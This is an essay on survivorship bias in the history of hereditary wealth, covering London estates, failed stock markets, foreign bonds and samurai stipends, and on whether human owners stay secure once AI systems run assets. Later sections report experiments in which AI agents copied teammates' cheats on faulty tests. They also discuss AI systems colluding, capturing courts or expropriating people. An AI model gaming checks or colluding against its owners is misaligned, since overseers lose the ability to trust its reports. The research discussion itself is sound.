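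London's five aristocratic families have a combined total of about 730 years of ownership since 1880, when their class began to lose power. Their survival would be good evidence that the annual risk of loss was below about 0.4% if someone had picked them at random in 1880, but people write about them because they survived. The Berkeleys also owned part of Mayfair, but they dropped off the list when they sold it in 1919, even though a sale is different from a seizure.

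Survivors may also have been safer from the start. Suppose half the 100 estates face an annual hazard of 2% and the other half 0.2%. The average hazard starts at 1.1% and falls to about 0.45% after a century because most of the vulnerable estates have gone, even though no estate has become safer.

### Stock markets that closed

Investors used to base most of their beliefs about long-run returns on shares on the United States, where shares did unusually well in the twentieth century. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 countries from as far back as the 1920s, including markets that had closed. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the others was 0.8%.

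These figures leave out dividends, so they suit a rentier who lives off her dividends and keeps her shares. Over 75 years, shares worth $1,000 would have grown to about $23,500 at the American rate and to about $1,800 at the median rate for the other countries.

Including failed markets also lowers the average world return. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the work, compares two indexes for 1921 to 1995. The index that followed each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35% a year. The other included the failed markets, on the assumption that their shareholders lost half their money, and returned 4.74%. Over the period, $1 would grow to about $50 at the first rate and about $32 at the second.

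The result depends on how much shareholders are assumed to lose when a market closes. In the 1999 version, Jorion and Goetzmann assumed a 75% loss if the market never reopened. If it did reopen, they spread the change in prices evenly over the gap. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, object that a share is worth nothing if the government can seize it or its owner at any time. They identified 13 events that ended or severely limited property and civil rights, such as Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 and the fall of France in 1940. They set the market's value to zero at each event and brought the country back into the index only when rights returned. By this method, $1 invested outside the United States in 1921 grew to about $47 by 1996, before adjusting for inflation, compared with about $102 by Jorion and Goetzmann's method.

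Neither a total loss nor a 75% loss describes a typical owner very well. Many Danish shareholders still had their shares when the German occupation ended in 1945, so a total loss overstates what they lost. Jewish owners in Germany lost nearly everything, so even 75% is too low for them.

Shareholders also got little warning. Markets that closed for good had fallen by 27% in the year before, according to the NBER summary, while those that later recovered had fallen by 16%. But Białkowski and Ronn found that Polish and French shares had fallen only about 23% from their early 1938 level before each country's defeat in the Second World War. Shares fell further in Britain (55%) and Sweden (36%), where the markets survived.

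Survivorship bias is a particular concern in young markets. In *Re-emerging Markets*, Goetzmann and Jorion (1999) simulated what happens when investors notice a market only if its prices end the period above a threshold. They found that the bias in yearly returns was related to how short the market's history was, and warned that investors who relied on past performance in emerging markets would probably be disappointed.

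### Two centuries of foreign bonds

A full count is much kinder to people who lent to foreign governments. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2019), in *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, gathered 266,134 monthly prices for 1,552 foreign-currency bonds that traded in London or New York between 1815 and 2016. They matched the prices with records of missed payments and with 313 debt restructurings, in which creditors had to accept worse terms. For each one they calculated the creditors' loss, or haircut:

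haircut = 1 − (present value of the new payments ÷ present value of the old payments)

The average haircut was 44% and the median 39%. Even so, an investor who held all the bonds would have earned an average of 6.85% a year after inflation, about four percentage points more than on British or American government bonds. The bonds paid high interest from the beginning, and governments in default often kept paying part of it. Within five years of a default, creditors' investments had, on average, returned to their value a year before the crisis.

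The returns leave out 1974 to 1994, when few such bonds traded and many governments defaulted on bank loans instead. Apart from that gap, the result doesn't seem to come from counting only survivors. Meyer and colleagues found similar returns when they repeated the calculation for 15 countries with more than a century of data each.

An individual bondholder could still do very badly. Meyer and colleagues compare their results with a 1989 study by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, who followed bonds from ten countries and found an average real return of only 2.5% a year, barely more than safe bonds paid. Russia and Turkey pulled down the average because both defaulted for decades after the First World War. Hundreds of thousands of French households had lent to Russia, and any that held only Russian bonds had no high interest from Argentine or Egyptian bonds to offset their losses.

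Average returns also don't show how long bondholders waited for a settlement after a default. Some defaults of the 1930s weren't settled until the 1980s. A widow who lived on the interest couldn't wait that long, though a bank could carry the bad bond on its books.

### Rich families in peaceful countries

The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed families without selecting those that had stayed rich. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), they chose rare surnames, whose holders were probably related, and looked up the wealth that 18,869 of these people left at death over five generations. They estimate that about 70–75% of a family's underlying advantage passed from each generation to the next.

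Even with that much persistence, great fortunes shrink relative to the average over several generations. The percentage applies to the logarithm of wealth, so families that start with 100 times the average would be expected to have about three or four times the average after passing their wealth down four times. Their descendants would still be comfortable, though few could live on investments alone. Part of the advantage may also have come from education and connections, which can't be confiscated.

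In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu emphasize how quickly the largest fortunes disperse. They report that only 34 names from the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. At a constant rate, about 7% of the remaining names would have left each year. But people left the list because they died, divided their money among heirs, gave it away or were overtaken by newer fortunes, and many of their families kept ownership of their assets and a large income.

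Starting from a list of the very rich creates a bias in the opposite direction. People tend to reach such a list after an unusually lucky run, so their relative wealth will probably fall afterwards even if ordinary rich families hold on to theirs. Clark and Cummins avoid most of this problem by including rare surnames whose holders were not rich.

### How the samurai lost their stipends

Japan's samurai had hereditary incomes for more than two centuries, but none of those incomes survived. The samurai originally farmed as well as fought. Their lords later gathered them in castle towns, where they lived on yearly grants of rice that farmers had paid as tax. Honjo (1927), in *The Decay of the Samurai Class*, describes them as a class that consumed but no longer produced, though many worked as officials.

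The stipends were less secure than they looked. Lords who ran short of money withheld between a tenth and six-tenths of their retainers' rice, calling it a loan but setting no date for returning it. The samurai could sometimes pass their losses on to others. In 1789 the shogun, Japan's military ruler, cancelled old debts that his direct retainers owed to moneylenders, who lost nearly 1.2 million gold coins.

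In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun's government in the emperor's name. According to Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, their new government soon took over paying the stipends of about 400,000 households, and these payments made up more than 30% of its yearly spending. It wanted that money for a modern army and new industries.

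The government began with samurai who had fought on the losing side, cutting their stipends nearly to subsistence. *The Samurai Disestablished*, by Sakeda and Akita, describes one of them, Abei Iwane. He received 16 koku of rice a year, while his father had received 65. A koku was roughly enough to feed one person for a year.

From December 1873, samurai with smaller stipends could exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8%. The bonds paid 24% of the old income each year. Nearly 95,000 samurai accepted within three years. Abei was eager to accept because he thought it unfair for other people's taxes to support him, but the governor of his prefecture kept obstructing him, probably out of kindness.

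In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. The income that a samurai kept was

part of old income left = years of income in the bond × interest rate

| Old stipend | Value of the bond | Interest | Part of old income left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen a year or more | 5 to 7.5 years' income | 5% | 25% to 37.5% |
| Less than 1,000 yen | up to 14 years' income | up to 7% | up to 98% |

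The government based its offer on stipends it had already cut, so the poorest samurai fared worse than they seem to have. If Abei had waited until 1876 and received the best terms, he would have kept less than a quarter of his father's stipend. The bonds also paid a fixed number of yen, whereas the old stipends had been set in rice. The price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, after the government printed money to fight a civil war.

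The Satsuma Rebellion was the last of four major samurai revolts within about a year. More than 30,000 men joined it and were defeated by the government's new army, but most samurai stayed out. Yamada argues that the government had already won over many of the people who could have led a larger revolt. About 30% of former samurai got jobs with the state, and at first they held nearly 80% of its posts. Many of the others lost their bonds in bad investments.

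The samurai fit poorly with Assadi's expectation that attacks on one group's property will frighten other owners. They had been the country's army and government, yet they lost their stipends within nine years of the revolution. Other owners had little reason for alarm, because the new government gave farmers title deeds to their land and kept paying interest on the bonds. It could also end the stipends without seizing anything, by paying out less of its own tax revenue.

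India's princes had a firmer promise, because the constitution guaranteed the tax-free allowances they received in return for giving up their states around independence. When the government tried to end their privileges by presidential order in 1970, the Supreme Court stopped it. The following year, Parliament amended the constitution and abolished the allowances.

### Why losses come together

These losses mostly came in clusters, not at a steady 1% a year. Of the 13 market breaks that Białkowski and Ronn list, 11 fell between 1938 and 1944. More than 40% of foreign bonds were in default at the worst points of the 1830s, the 1870s and the Great Depression, but almost none were in default between 1900 and 1913 or between 2006 and 2016.

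Governments have rarely repudiated foreign debt completely, and when they have, it has nearly always followed a change of regime. Communist governments cancelled such debts in Russia, China and Cuba. In five other cases a new government rejected the debts of a particular predecessor or rival. Benito Juárez of Mexico, for example, refused to pay the bonds issued by Maximilian, the emperor he had fought.

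Governments also took land and companies mainly in certain periods. By 1950, about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments that had taken most large private property or soon would. Stephen Kobrin counted 511 forced takeovers of foreign-owned businesses in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. They affected 1,535 firms, probably less than 5% of the foreign-owned firms in those countries.

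When losses cluster, a long quiet record is much weaker evidence than it appears. If the only danger to the 100 estates were a revolution that would take all of them at once and had a 1% chance of happening each year, an average of 37 would still survive the century. But the actual outcome would be either all 100 surviving, with a 37% chance, or none, with a 63% chance. A visitor who found all 100 might count 10,000 years of evidence but would have only 100, because every family faced the same risk of revolution.

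Survivorship bias is a serious problem for the British evidence because the London estates, the holders of Consols and the families with rare surnames were all under one state, which nobody has successfully invaded or overthrown since 1688. Their survival is therefore closer to a single case than to thousands of independent ones. Foreign bonds provide a better test because they cover many governments, including some that collapsed.

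### Caplan's hundred generations

On Econlib, Bryan Caplan used hazard arithmetic against Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live as retirees among ems, or emulated human brains. Thousands of years of em experience could pass in one human year. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the chance in a single human year was around 40%. That fits about 100 generations:

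1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%

Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope, which was a weaker promise, but he didn't identify a mistake in the calculation. Unsatisfied, Caplan asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" Hanson knew how often investments had failed, because he had shared the abstract of Jorion and Goetzmann's study on a mailing list almost twenty years earlier (Hanson 1997, *Some Econ Pessimism?*).

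Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation is a made-up number, but it favors the owners. If human generations last 30 years, the risk is less than 0.02% a year, and 100 generations would take 3,000 years. Few property claims have lasted that long. His alarming result comes from how fast the ems run, and it changes a great deal if we count differently. The table keeps the 0.5% risk and, except in the last row, assumes that ems run at 1,000 times human speed.

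| What carries a 0.5% risk | Number in one human year | Chance of expropriation |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1 | 0.5% |
| An em career of 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% |
| An em generation of 30 subjective years | 33 | 15% |
| A generation on Caplan's figures | 100 | 39% |

Calendar time makes sense if the danger comes from things that fast thinking can't hurry much, such as a bad harvest or the building of an army. Generations make sense if the danger is that newcomers feel no loyalty to a bargain they never made. But samurai stipends passed through many generations, with cuts along the way, and then disappeared within nine years of a revolution. Most of the losses in the studies above also came during wars, depressions or changes of regime, so counting crises probably fits the record best. If c is the chance of losing everything in one crisis and k is the number of crises, then

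chance of keeping the claim = (1 − c)ᵏ

Białkowski and Ronn's 13 breaks affected about a third of the 38 countries in their sample. An owner with a one-in-three chance of losing everything in each major crisis would have a 44% chance of getting through two and a 30% chance of getting through three. One in three is only a rough illustration, since many shareholders in those countries got their property back.

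Crises among ems might come faster than human ones, though perhaps not 1,000 times faster. Ems could quarrel, form parties and plan a coup at their own speed, but would still have to wait for factories and power stations. The risk might also fall over time if each generation that respected human property made the next more likely to do so. Caplan's calculation gives every generation the same 0.5% chance, so it leaves this out. A human owner would learn more from how often control of the courts and the army had changed hands than from how many generations had passed.

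## What changes when AI systems run the assets

Idle owners have mostly lost their property when somebody new took control of the courts, the army or the treasury. AI could lead to a similar change of control without a revolution, because governments might gradually hand the running of these institutions to AI systems. The security of human owners would then depend on whether the conditions that protected past owners still held.

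| What protected past owners | An example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers independent of the operators | Courts would evict London tenants who stayed after their leases ended | The same AI model could run the factory and help decide the court case |
| Operators whom owners could replace, and who couldn't easily act together | Jamaica's attorneys competed for estates to manage | The replacement might be a copy of the same model |
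| Operators who owned property or hoped to | London tenants could borrow against their leases | AI systems might own nothing, or nearly everything |
| Owners with votes or allies | Bondholders' Whig allies voted for the taxes that paid them | Governments might stop needing people's work, taxes or military service |
| A debtor or host that needed future credit | The Ottoman government accepted foreign tax collectors so that it could borrow again | People's savings might become too small to matter |

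Few owners had all five protections. A Dutch widow with Ottoman bonds had no vote in Istanbul and couldn't dismiss anyone there, but she still received some interest because the government wanted new loans.

### Courts that use the same AI as the factory

The Raja of Dinajpur lost his estate after the men who ran it and the men meant to supervise them had become almost the same group. Something similar could happen if an AI model managed a company's accounts and the auditor, the regulator and the court used copies of the same model.

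Human judges could still make the final decisions, and governments could require models from different developers. But a judge who can't follow the accounts has to trust whoever explains them. Bengal's estate accounts baffled most outsiders, and an AI-run company's records could be much harder to follow.

### Cheating among AI agents

Researchers can already test whether AI systems imitate each other's misconduct and whether they report it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code that got around the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

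Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing in a shared file that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing each other's code was enough to spread the cheating, without an organizer like the Land League, which Irish tenants had needed.

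Filan worried, in a conversation with Assadi on the AXRP podcast, that each AI might be very unlikely to take human property, but that once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and replied that AI systems might police each other.

Vaid's results give that reply some support. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats by agents that ran on the same model, so it did not cover for its copies. Cheating still spread after rejection, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labeled the first cheat, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted that cheat.

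The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. An owner might therefore use one company's model to check another's, much as absentee landlords relied on gossip from rival agents. The owner would need to choose the model carefully, because Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a competing model did.

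No agent in these experiments owned anything, could keep what it gained or had an owner to pay. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents copied a trick, which is much easier than planning a theft together and then keeping the proceeds. The habit didn't always last. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. The experiments show that misconduct can spread among AI operators without a conspiracy, but not that the operators would take over what they run.

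### If AI systems learn to cooperate in new ways

An owner could probably replace an AI system faster than a Bengal landlord could replace a steward, since a new model wouldn't need years to learn the accounts. Replacement works only if another AI system would take the job and evict the old one. Owners would lose that option if AI systems became much better at cooperating with each other than people are.

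Filan thinks such a jump is likely. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but people don't trade with them because ants can't understand an offer. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every important tool for cooperation. AI systems might, for example, simulate a possible business partner in detail to see whether it would cheat them.

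Assadi gave four replies:

- There may be no further jump.
- A jump may not matter between parties that already share a property system.
- If only some AI systems made the jump, the others would worry about being next.
- People might be able to upgrade themselves and take part. An AI could also simulate a person, perhaps by training a model on data about them.

The reply about AI systems that get left behind seems the most useful to idle owners because it doesn't require people to keep up, but it fails if those systems are too weak or too few to matter. Assadi accepts that his proposal offers little protection against a well-coordinated group of AI systems that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs it.

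The reply about shared property systems depends partly on how we interpret the British conquest of Tasmania, which Assadi treats as an exception. The island had been cut off for about 10,000 years, and by his account its people had lost many of their ancestors' tools. Filan asked whether AI would eventually be as far ahead of us as the British were of the Tasmanians. Assadi thinks it may be, but expects people and AI systems to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

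Tasmania's history suggests that a shared legal system may not be enough. Britain regarded Aboriginal Tasmanians as subjects under its law, and around 1830 the colony's governor had picture boards made showing that settlers would be hanged for killing Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal people for killing settlers. The courts never hanged a settler for killing an Aboriginal person. A government agent later persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to move to a smaller island, and the historian Henry Reynolds has argued that they went because of promises the government then broke. If so, they could make a bargain, but only people on the settlers' side could enforce it.

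### AI systems with property of their own

AI systems can't legally own anything today, so they have no property to protect. Assadi expects the first capable systems to be fairly easy to train to serve people, and even to hand over their wages voluntarily. He thinks their values will drift over many generations of models. He wants AI systems to have property by then, so that self-interest can protect people once training no longer does.

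Filan objected that developers who could train an AI to give away its wages could train it to do whatever else they wanted, which would make property rights seem unnecessary. Assadi agreed that they would be unnecessary if the training were guaranteed to work forever. His proposal is insurance in case the training fails, and people would have to set it up while they were still in charge.

Letting AI systems own property might make human titles safer but shrink the human share of wealth. Zvi argues that if AI systems could own capital, the systems seeking the best returns would get them, and AI would end up with all the capital even if everyone respected human titles. But if people refused to let AI systems own property, human owners would depend on those systems' obedience.

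### Votes that protect people but not shareholders

Human voters could threaten owners' wealth. Zvi expects that if people kept democratic control while wealth became extremely concentrated, they would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares of big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Existing shareholders would lose a great deal, but Americans with no shares would gain a claim on the income from AI, much as Norwegians have a claim on their oil fund.

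Votes are useful only if they influence the government and reflect what voters want. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can change what she wants just by deciding what to show her. Similarly, a shareholder who relied on an AI adviser could vote at every meeting and still end up approving whatever the operator had planned.

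### Losing every protection at once

Past owners who lost one protection usually had others. London's landlords lost control of Parliament, but the courts still protected them and many voters owned property too. Women who held Consols in 1850 couldn't vote, but the government needed lenders. Even landlords who did no work lived under a government that needed human soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Kulveit expects human labor, human force and human influence over the state to lose their value at the same time, which never happened to any past class of rentiers.

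A small calculation illustrates why this matters. Suppose each of the five protections has a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is

0.2⁵ = 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,000

If a single cause would remove all five, the chance is 20%. The numbers are made up, but the difference between them is why a long history of owners who survived partial losses may be a poor guide.

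People might keep some ability to resist. Assadi pointed out that weak groups have often made conquest difficult through insurgency. Filan replied that AI systems might be much better at security, and Assadi didn't want to rely on insurgency. His main argument depends on only one of the five conditions, that AI systems own property and fear for it. This makes it harder to refute than an argument that depends on all five, but owners would have no other protection if he is wrong.

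### What Anthropic's shareholders bought

A borrower that needs more money has a reason to treat even weak investors well, and AI developers still need a lot of it. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, offering 980 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Of the roughly $81 billion total, about $79 billion, before fees, was for the company and the rest was for existing shareholders who were selling.

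An investor who bought shares in the offering and did nothing else is an absentee owner. People still run the company, but if its AI, Claude, gradually took over their work, she would come to depend on an AI operator without buying or selling anything.

The shares on sale, called Class A, carry one vote each and an equal claim to any dividends the board decides to pay. They give the public very little control because, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), other classes of stock carry most of the power.

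| Class | Holder | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others, including the founders | Yes | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of votes in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | No votes, except where the law requires them |

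Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company between them, so their control far exceeds their share of the income. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means its trustees must pursue a stated goal.

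Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think this gives the company wide leeway. A board could accept lower profits to benefit humanity without breaking its duty to shareholders.

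The enforcers are all human institutions. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company that misleads investors, and shareholders can sue directors in Delaware's courts. Delaware law lets investors in a listed public benefit corporation sue over the balancing duty if together they hold shares worth at least $2 million (about 24,100 shares at the offer price), so most small investors would have to join a group. None of these enforcers depends on Claude for its authority, so for now Anthropic's shareholders have the same kind of protection as General Motors' shareholders. But if Claude came to run much of Anthropic and the shareholders disliked its work, they couldn't replace it, because they can't replace the people in charge of it.

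Investors paid $83 a share despite a filing that warned of "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Their purchase is weak evidence of whether they expect human ownership to last. If an investor discounts future income by 10% a year, less than 6% of a constant dividend's value today comes from payments after the first 30 years. An investor who feared that AI would eventually end all human ownership would also have nowhere safer to put the money.

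### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Good behavior by AI systems that people can still shut down is weak evidence, because both views predict it. More useful evidence would come from cases where an operator could stop paying an owner and expect to get away with it.

Researchers could create such cases on a small scale by adapting Vaid's method. They could give some agents their own accounts to save in and spend from, require all the agents to pay part of their earnings to an idle human, and then let them discover that nobody was checking the payments. If agents with savings kept paying and reported those that stopped, while agents without savings did neither, Assadi's argument would look much stronger. If agents respected each other's accounts but emptied the human's, that would support the critics who expect AI systems to treat us as a farmer treats hens. Agents might behave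 differently with real fortunes at stake, but the results would still be more relevant than examples of code that cheats on a test.

How AI companies treat their shareholders will also provide evidence. Anthropic needed outside investors in 2026. If AI companies eventually fund all their growth from profits and still pay dividends to shareholders who lack the votes to demand them, those owners will have kept their income after losing at least one source of leverage, the companies' need for their money. If the companies instead keep the profits indefinitely, or issue new shares that dilute the public's stake, shareholders could lose most of their income even though they still own all their shares.

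Courts and governments may give owners the clearest warning. It would be a good sign if judges could still work out what an AI-run company had done with owners' money and make the company pay it back. Owners would have reason to worry if judges could reach a decision only by asking the model that ran the company, or if governments that depended on taxes from AI companies stopped responding to changes in what voters wanted.
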